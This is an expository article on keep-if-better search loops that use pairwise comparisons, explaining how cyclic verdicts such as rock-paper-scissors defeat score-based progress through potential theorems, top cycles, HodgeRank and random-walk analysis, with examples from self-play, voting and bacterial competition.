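# Keep-if-better loops when pairwise comparisons can be cyclic

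## The keep-if-better loop and the pairwise test

A keep-if-better loop is a search procedure that holds one candidate, tries a variation of it, and keeps the variation if it beats the original in a test. The candidate can be almost anything that someone can vary and test, such as the weights of a neural network, a computer program, the wording of a prompt, or the rules of a game. Optimisation textbooks call the simplest version hill climbing.

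The keep-if-better loop is an old idea that coding agents have revived. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) describe autoresearch, in which an AI agent proposes changes to machine-learning code, runs full training jobs and keeps the changes that improve a metric. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a minimal version. According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), its agent modifies training code, runs a fixed-length experiment, keeps or discards the change, and continues unattended overnight.

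In autoresearch, the test produces a number. Many other loops have no such number and instead compare two candidates directly to decide which is better. Unlike numbers, which can always be put in order, pairwise verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It is then much less clear what the loop achieves.

### The loop step by step

The candidate that the loop holds at the moment is the incumbent. A proposer generates variations, and it may be random mutation, a training run, a language model or a person. The variation now under test is the challenger. The comparator is the test that says which of the two is better. The whole procedure is then:

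1. Choose a starting candidate and make it the incumbent.
2. Have the proposer generate a challenger, usually by a small change to the incumbent.
3. Give the incumbent and the challenger to the comparator.
4. If the comparator prefers the challenger, make the challenger the new incumbent. Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Go back to step 2, until time or money runs out.

The loop stores only the incumbent, so the proposer can later offer a candidate that has already been replaced. The loop also never compares the new incumbent with anything older than the candidate it has just replaced.

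### With a fixed score, the loop climbs

Suppose that every candidate x has a numerical score f(x) that depends only on x and stays the same throughout the run, and that the test measures this score without error. The loop then replaces the current candidate x with a challenger y exactly when f(y) > f(x).

After each round, the incumbent is either the old candidate, with its old score, or a challenger with a higher one. If x₀, x₁, x₂, … are the successive incumbents, then f(x₀) ≤ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) ≤ …, so the incumbent's score never falls. The loop also cannot return to a candidate it has replaced, because that candidate scores lower than the current incumbent. With n candidates, the loop can therefore make at most n − 1 replacements.

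The loop settles at a local optimum, a candidate that scores at least as high as every variation the proposer can reach from it. Suppose six candidates in a row have scores 2, 5, 3, 4, 9 and 7, and the proposer can only step to a neighbour. A loop that starts at the first candidate moves to the second, with score 5, and stays there because the neighbours score 2 and 3. A loop that starts at the fourth candidate moves to the fifth, with score 9. So the loop can end well below the best score, but every change it keeps raises the score.

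Some loops also accept ties. *The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Automatic Game Improvement* (2017) gives pseudocode for a loop that tunes a game with 30 parameters by changing one at random and keeping the change if the new score is at least as high as the best so far. Such a loop can move between candidates of equal score, and even revisit one, but the score never falls.

But the condition that the test measures the score without error matters. The score in that example comes from three games, with AI controllers of three skill levels. If another three games would give a different score, the actual quality of the game may fall even though the recorded score never does.

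### Replacing the score with a verdict

Often no score is available. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023) contrasts a foot race with a game of chess. A stopwatch can measure each runner's speed, so a score exists even if the officials record only who finished first. Chess skill has no such direct measure, so we learn about it by having people play each other.

Cost is another reason. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in loops that improve prompts and programs, a reliable score takes expertise and labelled examples that can cost more than running the system itself. The usual loop accepts a new version when it scores higher than the old one. Their loop instead has a language model compare the two versions' outputs, and accepts the new version when the model judges it better.

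The pairwise test changes one line of the algorithm, but the argument that the loop climbs relied on the transitivity of numbers. If one number is greater than a second, and the second is greater than a third, then the first is greater than the third. In a review of voting methods, *p-orderings* (2025) notes that 6 > 4 and 4 > 1 can never occur with 1 > 6, whereas "beats head-to-head" has no such guarantee. A loop with a pairwise test ensures that each incumbent beat the one immediately before it, but not that it would beat the one two places back.

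Rock, paper, scissors is the standard illustration. The three objects are the candidates, the rules of the game are the comparator, and the loop starts with rock.

| Round | Incumbent | Challenger | Winner | New incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | paper | paper |
| 2 | paper | scissors | scissors | scissors |
| 3 | scissors | rock | rock | rock |

Each replacement is an improvement by the loop's only standard, but after three replacements the loop holds rock again. If the proposer keeps offering all three objects, the loop never settles, because each incumbent has a challenger that beats it. The loop rejects losing challengers, such as rock offered against paper, so the accepted changes always go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A log of a long run could list 300 improvements and end with the candidate it began with.

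No score f can describe rock-paper-scissors, because it would need f(paper) > f(rock), f(scissors) > f(paper) and f(rock) > f(scissors), which together make f(rock) greater than itself. *Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021) gives a biological version, in which an imaginary population of rocks evolves into paper and then into scissors. Each new form is fitter than the one it replaces, but the scissors are no fitter than their rock ancestors.

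Real rivals can beat each other in a cycle when there is more than one way to win. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023) examined three strains of a gut bacterium: one makes a toxin, one resists it and one is sensitive to it. The resistant strain grew faster than the toxin producer, and the sensitive strain grew faster than the resistant one, but the producer can poison the sensitive strain.

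### Terms for pairwise records

A comparator is any rule that takes two candidates and returns the better one. A chess match is a comparator for players, and a committee vote is a comparator for proposals.

The margin is how strongly one candidate beats another. In matches, it can be measured as the win rate minus one half, so if B wins 60% of its games against A, B's margin over A is 0.10. The basic loop uses only which candidate won, so narrow and wide wins have the same effect.

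A cycle is a chain of candidates in which each loses to the next and the last loses to the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on voting, defines a cycle in a graph as a sequence of points that ends where it started, with an arrow from each point to the next. Cycles can have more than three candidates, but if every pair has a winner, any longer cycle includes three candidates that form a cycle of their own. Suppose A loses to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If A beats C, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if C beats A, then A, C and D do. This is why researchers who look for cycles need to count only triples.

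Judges who are each consistent can produce a cycle when their votes are combined. *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* (2017) gives the classic example of a committee of three. One member ranks a above b above c, another ranks b above c above a, and the third ranks c above a above b. In pairwise votes, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. A single judge with three criteria can produce the same cycle by picking whichever candidate is ahead on two of them.

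A comparator is intransitive if B can beat A and C can beat B without C beating A. The strongest case is a cycle, where A beats C. In a milder case, A and C tie, like two chess players who draw all their games. When A and C tie, a loop that has moved from A to B to C can return directly to A and repeat the sequence only if it accepts ties as well as wins.

Biologists sometimes use "non-transitivity" more broadly. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) applies it to any departure from additivity between strains. If B leads A by 4% and C leads B by 1%, then C should lead A by 5%, and a lead of only 2% would count as a violation. Even with that 2% lead, the strains still have a consistent order, so a keep-if-better loop would not cycle among them.

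A tournament is a complete record of who beats whom, usually drawn as a graph with one arrow per pair. Three candidates need three arrows and ten need 45. In rock, paper, scissors, the three arrows form a ring. (In evolutionary computing, "tournament" can also mean a single contest among several individuals.) The loop never has the complete record, because it makes one comparison per round and doesn't store the candidate it rejects.

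A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head. Among A, B and C, if A beats both B and C, then A is the Condorcet winner regardless of how B and C compare. Rock, paper and scissors have no Condorcet winner, and *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) notes that in general one need not exist. A Condorcet winner can also exist when the other candidates form a cycle, as would happen if a fourth object beat rock, paper and scissors.

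### Certain verdicts and probable ones

In rock-paper-scissors, paper always beats rock, but most comparators are less reliable and can give different verdicts on the same two candidates on different days. It therefore makes sense to give each pair a probability that y beats x in one contest, and to call y the better candidate if that probability is above one half.

The result of comparing two versions may vary even when the comparator is deterministic. The language model in Liu and colleagues' loop chooses words without randomness, so it should give the same verdict every time on a given pair of outputs. But the loop draws three new examples each round, and the newer version may win on one batch and lose on the next.

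Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, ran a keep-if-better loop on neural networks that play backgammon. They compare a contest between two closely matched players to tossing a biased coin, and say it can take dozens or even hundreds of games to find out who is better. At different stages they required the challenger to win three games out of four, five out of six, or seven out of eight.

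If the games are independent, a slightly worse challenger that wins 45% of its games passes the three-out-of-four test about 24% of the time and the seven-out-of-eight test about 2% of the time. A slightly better challenger, with a 55% win rate, passes them about 39% and 6% of the time. The stricter test therefore blocks nearly all slightly worse challengers, but also most slightly better ones.

Comparisons with uncertain outcomes can still have a true cycle in their win probabilities. Take three dice, each with every number on two faces. Die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. The higher roll wins. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three dice have an average roll of 5, so they would tie on a score based on the average. Each win probability is only about 0.06 above one half, so a loop that decided on a single roll of each die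 would choose the die less likely to win four times in nine.

A loop with uncertain verdicts can return to an earlier candidate because the win probabilities form a cycle, or because a worse challenger won by chance. The return alone does not show which happened.

### Systems that use such a test

Pairwise tests turn up in several fields that do not have much else in common.

- In self-play training a program learns a game by playing against versions of itself, and in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, a new player replaced the best one so far if it won 55% of their games, a step that the later AlphaZero dropped.
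- In coevolutionary search candidates evolve against other candidates instead of a fixed task, as in the work of Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, where a language model writes programs that fight for control of a simulated computer.
- Prompt and program optimisers can use a language model as the judge between an old version and a new one, which is the design that Liu and colleagues tested, though with a pool of candidates in place of a single incumbent.
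- Natural selection among competing strains works by head-to-head contest too, and in a yeast population that Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied over 1,000 generations, intermediate cells outcompeted their ancestors, late cells outcompeted the intermediate ones, and late cells often lost to the ancestors.

A keep-if-better loop with a fixed and exact score raises that score until no variation within reach can raise it further. With a cyclic comparator, no number goes up at every step, but the loop can still make progress. Pollack and Blair found cycles among their backgammon players, yet their loop started from a network with every weight at zero and ended with one that won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. Does a keep-if-better loop with a pairwise test maximise anything, and if not, what does it do?

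## When a pairwise test is equivalent to a score

A keep-if-better loop with a fixed and exact score never returns to a candidate it has replaced. Conversely, if the set of candidates is finite and the changes a loop accepts can never form a cycle, then there is a score that rises with every accepted change, even if the comparator returns only which candidate is better.

### The potential theorem

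The loop's choices among a finite set of candidates can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from x to y whenever the loop would replace x with y. A potential assigns a number P(x) to each candidate x so that P(y) > P(x) whenever an arrow runs from x to y. A potential exists if and only if the graph contains no directed cycle.

If the comparisons contain a cycle, no potential exists, because its value would have to rise at every step around the cycle and still end where it began. No score fits rock, paper, scissors for the same reason.

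Now suppose there is no cycle. Let P(x) be the number of arrows in the longest chain that ends at x. No chain visits the same candidate twice, because the part between the two visits would be a cycle. With n candidates, P(x) is therefore at most n − 1. If an arrow runs from x to y, adding it to the longest chain that ends at x gives a chain that ends at y and is one arrow longer. So P(y) ≥ P(x) + 1, which means P rises along every arrow.

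For example, suppose the loop would replace A with B or D, and either of those with C, while B and D tie. Then P is 0 for A, 1 for B and D, and 2 for C. The numbers 0, 5, 6 and 100 for A, B, D and C would work just as well, because a potential only has to rise along the arrows and the sizes of the gaps don't matter. Working out the numbers requires knowing the verdicts, so the theorem does not save any comparisons.

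In game theory, the result goes back to a 1996 paper by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Several players each choose a strategy, and a player improves by switching to one that pays her more while the others keep theirs. A game has the finite improvement property if no series of such switches can go on forever. A generalised ordinal potential assigns each combination of strategies a number that rises whenever any player improves. Kukushkin (2010) reports in *On continuous ordinal potential games* that Monderer and Shapley showed that a finite game has such a potential exactly when it has the finite improvement property, and exactly when its improvements contain no cycle. An endless series of improvements in a finite game must contain a cycle because it eventually returns to an earlier combination.

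A keep-if-better loop is the one-player case. Kukushkin points out that his approach needs no utility functions, only a preference relation for each player, and that this relation need not be transitive. With one player, an equilibrium is an option that no other option beats.

A potential can be a quantity that nobody is trying to maximize. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives an example with n firms that each choose how much to produce. Each firm i tries to maximize its own profit, qᵢ(Π(Q) − c), where qᵢ is its output, Π(Q) is the price at total output Q, and c is the cost per unit. The potential is q₁ · … · qₙ · (Π(Q) − c), which is firm i's profit multiplied by the outputs of all the other firms. Those outputs stay fixed when only firm i changes its own, so the potential rises whenever a firm's change raises its own profit.

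### Full scores, thresholds and cycles

In the best case, the comparator picks a winner for every pair and is transitive, so there is a score f such that y beats x exactly when f(y) > f(x). A candidate's number of wins is one such score, because if y beats x, then y also beats everything x beats and has at least one more win. When every pair has a winner, any cycle of more than three candidates includes three that form a cycle themselves, so checking the 120 triples among ten candidates shows whether such a score exists.

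Evolutionary biology has its own version of this result. The incumbent is the resident type, the challenger is a rare mutant, and the test is whether the mutant can spread. In the simplest case one can hope for, according to *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011), evolution always maximises some function of a trait, which gives an absolute measure of fitness. *Frequency dependence 3.0* gives the exact conditions for this, from a theorem by Gyllenberg and Service. If Y fails to invade X, then X must succeed in invading Y. And if Y can at least match X, and Z can at least match Y, then Z must at least match X.

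The condition on swapped roles also matters for other loops. A comparator that favours whichever candidate is new would replace A with B and then B with A, which is a cycle of length two.

Many loops accept a challenger only if it wins by more than some threshold, like the 55% rule in AlphaGo Zero. Suppose B wins 60% of its games against A, C wins 60% against B, and C wins only 52% against A. With a 55% threshold, the loop would replace A with B and B with C, but not A with C. This comparator is intransitive, and no score f reproduces all its decisions, because f(C) > f(B) > f(A) would imply that C replaces A. The loop still halts, because assigning 0, 1 and 2 to A, B and C gives a potential, a number that rises with every replacement.

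The loop may halt at a worse candidate, though. Suppose three candidates have measured qualities 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and the loop accepts only improvements of more than 1. Every accepted change raises quality, so quality is a potential here. A loop that starts at 0 can move to 1.4, but one that starts at 0.7 stays there, even if the proposer keeps offering the best candidate.

A threshold also doesn't remove every cycle. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each in 60% of the games, then all three wins pass the 55% rule and no potential exists.

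A loop can sometimes halt even when the comparisons contain a cycle. If a fourth object beats rock, paper and scissors, the loop may cycle through those three several times, but it stops once the proposer offers the fourth. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* studies games of this sort, where from every starting point some series of improvements leads to an equilibrium, although others may cycle. Such games have a weak potential, which rises along some series of improvements but not necessarily all. They also have an acyclic scheduler, a rule that guarantees convergence by forbidding certain moves.

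### Only the comparisons that can happen matter

There is an arrow from x to y only if the comparator prefers y to x and the proposer can offer y while x is the incumbent. Suppose that in rock, paper, scissors the proposer never offers rock when scissors is the incumbent. The only arrows left run from rock to paper and from paper to scissors. Assigning 0 to rock, 1 to paper and 2 to scissors then gives a potential, and the loop halts at scissors even though the comparator is still cyclic.

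If the candidates are arranged in a line and the proposer offers only neighbours, then any comparator whose verdict does not depend on which candidate is the incumbent has a potential function. The loop would have to cross some link in both directions to return to its starting point, and the comparator allows each link to be crossed in only one direction.

Cycles can form in more ways when more pairs of candidates can be compared. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, count the independent closed loops in a connected network as E − m + 1, where m is the number of competitors and E is the number of pairs that can meet. Ten candidates in a line have nine links and no closed loops. If any of the ten can challenge any other, there are 45 links and 36 independent closed loops. Strang and colleagues also prove that, in a model where randomly drawn traits decide the contests, competition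 becomes more cyclic on average as more pairs can meet. So a proposer that can rewrite a candidate completely gives a cyclic comparator more opportunities to produce cycles than one that makes small edits.

Missing pairs also make cycles harder to find. Checking triples is enough only when every pair has been compared, the case *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) covers. Strang and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 0.99, and the other two pairs are never compared. Checking triples would miss this cycle because no three of the four have all been compared with one another.

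### Infinite sets of candidates

On an infinite set, a potential still rules out cycles, but the absence of cycles no longer guarantees a potential. A standard example is a judge who compares designs by safety and looks at cost only when safety is exactly equal, where both can be any real number. The judge's comparisons are complete and transitive, but no real-valued score matches them.

To see why, take a cheap design and an expensive one at each safety level. The two designs would need different scores, and the gaps between their scores could not overlap for different safety levels. Every gap contains a fraction, so each safety level would have its own fraction. This is impossible if safety can be any real number, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

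This problem arises only for uncountable sets, whose members can't be listed. If the candidates can be listed, the absence of cycles again guarantees a potential, but the loop may never halt, because there could be an infinite sequence of candidates in which each beats the one before.

Kukushkin proves that if there are no improvement cycles, the strategy sets are compact and the preferences are suitably continuous, then some finite series of improvements leads from any starting point to within any chosen distance of an equilibrium. A later paper, Kukushkin's *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games* (2017), defines potential games by the absence of cycles, whether or not a numerical potential exists.

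A loop on a computer with fixed memory has finitely many candidates, so the finite theorem applies. But the bound of n − 1 replacements is then far too large to be useful in practice.

### Splitting margins into a score and a circular part

The theorem uses only the direction of each arrow. With margins, it is possible to say how much of a record a score can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, present a method called HodgeRank, which finds the scores whose differences come closest to the margins, by least squares. Whatever the scores leave unexplained is the circular part:

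margin of y over x = s(y) − s(x) + circular part

The cyclic parts of a candidate's winning and losing margins add up to zero. When every pair has been compared and all pairs count equally, a candidate's score is its average margin against all candidates, counting its margin against itself as zero.

Suppose B beats A by 3, C beats B by 2, and A beats C by 1. The average margins are (−3 + 1)/3 = −2/3 for A, (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3 for B, and (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 for C. Only differences between scores matter, so we can add 2/3 to each and get 0 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C.

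| Pair | Margin | Score difference | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C over B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A over C | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A loop on these three candidates does not always raise the score. The score rises by 1 when B replaces A, stays the same when C replaces B, and falls by 1 when A replaces C. The comparator accepts the last change because the circular part adds 2, which outweighs the loss of 1.

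Jiang and colleagues measure inconsistency with a cyclicity ratio, the sum of the squared circular parts divided by the sum of the squared margins. Here it is 12/14, or 86%. For six films that Netflix customers had rated, the ratio was between 0.30% and 1.15%, depending on how the margins were calculated. Even so, the order of the films *Witness* and *October Sky* was unreliable, because in two triples that included both, the average circular part was about four times the difference between their scores.

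A large circular part does not always produce a cycle in the verdicts. If C in the example gained two points of score, it would beat B by 4 and A by 1. The candidates would then have a consistent order, although the circular part would still be 2 per pair. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) calls such a cycle hidden, and calls a cycle overt when it shows in the verdicts.

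Strang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.99, and A beats C with probability only 0.51. The cyclicity ratio is about 66% when margins are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. But A is still favored over both B and C, and B is favored over C, so no loop would cycle among them.

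The size of the circular part also depends on the scale used for the margins. With log-odds, it is zero exactly when the win probabilities fit the Elo model used for chess ratings. Suppose three players fit that model, and B beats A 90% of the time and C beats B 90% of the time. Then C beats A about 98.8% of the time. If we instead measure margins as win rate minus one half, they are 0.40, 0.40 and about 0.49, but the last would have to be 0.80 to match a score. The circular part is then about 0.10 per pair, even though the players' ranking is perfectly consistent.

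A candidate's score from this split also depends on which other candidates are in the set. If we add an exact copy of A to the example, the average margins become −0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so B now scores higher than C, although the verdict between B and C has not changed. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues extend the split to infinite sets, such as all the possible weights of a neural network, by averaging over a probability distribution of opponents, so the scores can change with the distribution.

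### Redescribing a cyclic loop as a maximiser

A keep-if-better loop with cyclic comparisons has no potential over its candidates, but it may maximise something else, and there are at least four ways to describe it as doing so.

One way to fit a score to cyclic comparisons is to assign utility to whole histories instead of candidates. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, rock at the start and rock after three replacements then count as different outcomes, and the number of replacements so far is a potential, because it rises with every accepted change. But this works for any loop. If we reversed every verdict, so that the loop always kept the loser, the number of replacements would still rise. A utility over histories is informative only if it rules out some behaviour in advance. For example, someone might value variety and subtract a point whenever an old candidate returns. A loop that keeps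 going back to rock would then lose points.

Another option is to say that the goal changes with each incumbent. Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play this way, with each opponent w defining a different objective, to beat w by a large margin. This description correctly predicts which challengers the loop accepts. It also explains why changing opponents can help even when a fixed score exists, since training against a much weaker opponent gives almost no signal about how to improve.

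If every margin is a difference between two scores, all these objectives agree, so the best candidate against one opponent is the best against all. In the example with margins 3, 2 and 1, the objectives conflict because B is best against A, C is best against B, and A is best against C. Each replacement improves the objective for its own round, but there is no single objective that every replacement improves. Any series of choices maximises something if we can pick a new objective for each round after seeing what happened.

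In the 1980s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a utility theory in which the goal stays fixed but is a function of two options instead of one. The function φ(y, x) is positive when y is preferred to x. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). It is also bilinear, so its value for a lottery is the average of its values for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

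For a finite list of candidates without lotteries, this description adds nothing, because φ can be the table of margins. With lotteries, it makes predictions that could be wrong. In the example, φ(B, A) = 3 and φ(C, A) = −1, so an even chance of B or C should beat A by 1. A judge who preferred A to that lottery would refute the description. Even where the theory holds, φ is positive at every step of the cycle and the loop still returns to the candidate it started with, so φ does not give the loop a score that increases with each step.

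A two-argument function can also be informative if it has to be simple. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of preferences between language-model responses. The model gives each response a short list of numbers and calculates φ from two such lists. Huang and colleagues prove that with only two numbers per response, the model cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. Longer lists can, but for any fixed length there is some cycle the model cannot represent. They therefore add an ordinary score to the circular term. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that judge responses, the combined model did better than either a score or the circular model alone, by 1.23% with one small language model.

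The loop does not minimise exploitability either, which is the remaining possible goal. A candidate's exploitability is the largest margin by which any rival beats it, and the definition extends to mixtures, which choose a candidate at random with fixed probabilities. In the example, A has exploitability 3, B has 2 and C has 1. The loop lowers exploitability as it moves from A to B to C, then raises it back to 3 when A replaces C.

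A mixture of the three can be less exploitable than any one of them. If we choose A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2, then B's average margin over the mixture is 3 × 1/3 − 2 × 1/2 = 0, and A's and C's are also zero. Every finite set of candidates has a mixture that no candidate beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium. Minimizing exploitability is a real objective, because each mixture has a fixed exploitability and some mixtures are less exploitable than others. But a process that holds only one candidate at a time can't reach this mixture, so Balduzzi and colleagues measure the performance of populations instead.

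When a fixed score decides every contest, the candidate with the highest score has zero exploitability on its own, and exploitability adds no information about the winner beyond the score. Zero exploitability can also be too easy to reach. Balduzzi and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium is trivial if a player can always force a tie, even if the game has many strategies and counter-strategies worth discovering.

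## What the loop does on a finite set of candidates

A keep-if-better loop stores only its incumbent, so the next incumbent depends only on the current one and the challenger. If the proposer picks challengers at random with fixed probabilities, the loop is a random walk on the tournament, the complete record of which candidate beats which. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein compare this walk to table tennis in which the winner stays at the table and a random new player replaces the loser.

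For now, suppose that every pair has a winner, that the comparator always gives the same verdict on the same pair, and that the proposer can offer any candidate at any time.

### The loop ends up in the top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set of candidates whose members each beat every candidate outside it. If we add a fourth candidate that loses to rock, paper and scissors, the top cycle is rock, paper and scissors. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the top cycle's only member. Otherwise the top cycle has at least three members (Miller 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*). It can't have exactly two, because one would beat the other and therefore be a Condorcet winner.

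Every member of the top cycle beats every outsider, so a loop that starts outside the cycle enters it as soon as the proposer offers a member, and then never leaves. If the proposer offers a member with probability q in each round, the chance that the loop is still outside after t rounds is (1 − q)ᵗ. With q = 0.1, this is about 0.5% after 50 rounds.

Once inside the top cycle, a loop that runs forever visits every member infinitely often. Let R be the set of candidates the loop can reach from any given member x, including x itself. If a candidate outside R beat a member of R, the loop could reach that candidate too, so every member of R must beat every candidate outside it. The top cycle is the smallest set with this property, and R lies inside it, so R is the whole top cycle. The loop can therefore get from any member to any other, so it keeps returning to each one.

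The loop stops only if there is a Condorcet winner, and only after the proposer offers that candidate. If the proposer does so once in 1,000 rounds on average, the wait averages 1,000 rounds, however many improvements the loop accepts in the meantime.

The random order of the challengers matters here. Suppose B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. A fourth candidate, D, beats A but loses to B and C. All four are in the top cycle. But if the loop starts at A and the proposer repeatedly offers B, D, C and A in that order, D is always compared with B and loses, so the loop never holds D.

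### How long the loop holds each candidate

The stationary distribution is the share of time the loop spends at each candidate in the long run. The loop arrives at each candidate as often as it leaves in the long run, which determines these shares. Laslier and Laslier (2013), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, describe this random walk for any proposal probabilities. Which candidates the loop keeps visiting depends only on which ones the proposer can offer, while the shares also depend on how often it offers each one.

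Suppose there are three candidates, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The proposer offers A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. When A is the incumbent, only B can replace it, which happens with probability 0.3 per round. Similarly, C replaces B with probability 0.1 when B is the incumbent, and A replaces C with probability 0.6 when C is the incumbent.

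The accepted changes always go from A to B to C and back to A, so in the long run all three kinds of change are equally common. If a, b and c are the shares of time, then

0.3a = 0.1b = 0.6c

This gives b = 3a and c = a/2. The shares add up to one, so a = 2/9, b = 6/9 and c = 1/9.

| Candidate | How often the proposer offers it | Loses to | Average stay | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | B | 3.3 rounds | 22% |
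| B | 30% | C | 10 rounds | 67% |
| C | 10% | A | 1.7 rounds | 11% |

The loop holds B two thirds of the time, but B is no better than the others in the recorded comparisons, where each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. B stays longest because the proposer rarely offers C, the only candidate that can replace it. If the proposer offered C 60% of the time and A 10%, with the same verdicts, the loop would hold C 67% of the time and B only 11%.

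Something similar can happen in living populations. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* each made a toxin that killed one of the others, in a cycle. The strain with the weakest toxin took over the plate because the only strain that could kill it was killed by the strongest toxin.

If the proposer offers all candidates equally often, the shares depend only on the verdicts. Brandt and colleagues give an example with four candidates:

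- a beats b and c
- b beats c and d
- c beats d
- d beats a

The loop then holds a for 40% of the time, b for 30%, c for 10% and d for 20%. Both c and d have one win, but d gets twice as much time as c because it beats a, which the loop holds most often. Picking the candidate with the largest share of time is one of several ways to choose a winner from a cyclic record.

But even with equal proposals, the loop can move to a candidate that every voter considers worse than one it held earlier. Miller gives three voters whose majority verdicts produce this record. In the letters used here, their rankings are d, a, b, c; a, b, c, d; and b, c, d, a. A loop that goes by majority verdicts can replace b with a, a with d, and d with c, even though all three voters prefer b to c. The loop spends 10% of its time at c.

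The Nash equilibrium mixture is the one against which no rival wins more often than it loses. Laslier and Laslier prove that if the proposer draws challengers from this mixture, the share of time each candidate spends as the incumbent equals its probability in the mixture. In a three-candidate cycle, each share is a third. But the proposer would have to know the mixture already. With the proposal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, a rival that always played C would beat the incumbent 67% of the time and lose to it only 22% of the time.

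### Apparent progress

In the three-candidate example, the loop accepts a challenger in one round out of five on average, because 0.3 × 2/9 + 0.1 × 6/9 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.2. A run of 1,500 rounds produces about 300 accepted improvements. Three improvements make one lap of the cycle, so the run completes about 100 laps, usually between 87 and 113.

Now suppose that the candidates are players, that each accepted challenger wins 75% of its games against the incumbent, and that the loop plays enough games to get every verdict right. In Elo chess ratings, a 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or about 191 points. After 300 replacements, the loop is back at the candidate it started with, but someone who added 191 points for each replacement would conclude that it had gained about 57,000 points. For comparison, the best human chess players have ratings of about 2,800.

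Each of the 300 results is correct, but adding them up is a mistake, because all three players have the same score and the 191 points of each win come entirely from the cycle.

A single game or match against the starting candidate may not reveal the problem. If the loop started at A, then after 301 replacements it holds B, which beats A 75% of the time, so the loop seems to have made some progress. After one more replacement it holds C, which loses to A 75% of the time.

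### Proposers limited to small variations

So far the proposer could offer any candidate at any time. Most real proposers make small changes to the incumbent, so many pairs of candidates are never compared. The loop may then have several traps, which are sets of candidates that the loop can move around in but never leave. *What preferences can* (2026), a paper on learning in games, calls these sets sink equilibria and states that all long-run behaviour occurs inside them.

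Suppose A, B and C form the usual cycle and the proposer can turn any of them into any other. It can also turn D into A or E, and A or E back into D, but D loses to both. It can make no other changes. If the loop starts at D and the proposer offers A first, the loop cycles through A, B and C forever. If the proposer offers E first, the loop stays at E forever, because the proposer can only turn E into D, which loses to E.

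Both guarantees about the top cycle then fail. If E would beat all the others, making it the Condorcet winner, a loop that has entered the cycle of A, B and C never compares E with its current candidate. If E would lose to A, B and C, a loop at E never enters the top cycle.

*Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications* (2024) illustrates the same situation in games, with one trap containing a single state and another containing several. Offering moves in random order can help a process leave a cycle that has an exit, but a trap has no exit. The paper's remedy is to restart from random points.

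In principle, one can find the traps in advance. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) shows that an algorithm can find all of a game's sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the size of its full payoff table. For some games with a much shorter description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Most loops are closer to this harder case, because nobody can write out a table of all possible programs or prompts.

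Small steps do not always create cyclic traps, though. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) studies large random games in which one player changes strategy at a time. A combination of strategies corresponds to a candidate, and one player's change to a small variation. An equilibrium is a combination that no player can improve on alone. If there are many players with few strategies each, then almost certainly every other combination has a path of improvements to every equilibrium. So if an equilibrium exists, a random sequence of improvements eventually stops at one, although chance may decide which. The result applies to random payoffs, and the loop may still take a long time to reach an equilibrium.

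### One pass through a fixed list

Sometimes the proposer has a fixed list of candidates and offers each one only once. The loop compares the first with the second, the winner with the third, and so on. Committees often vote on motions this way, and political scientists have studied how the order affects the outcome since at least Miller's *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (1977).

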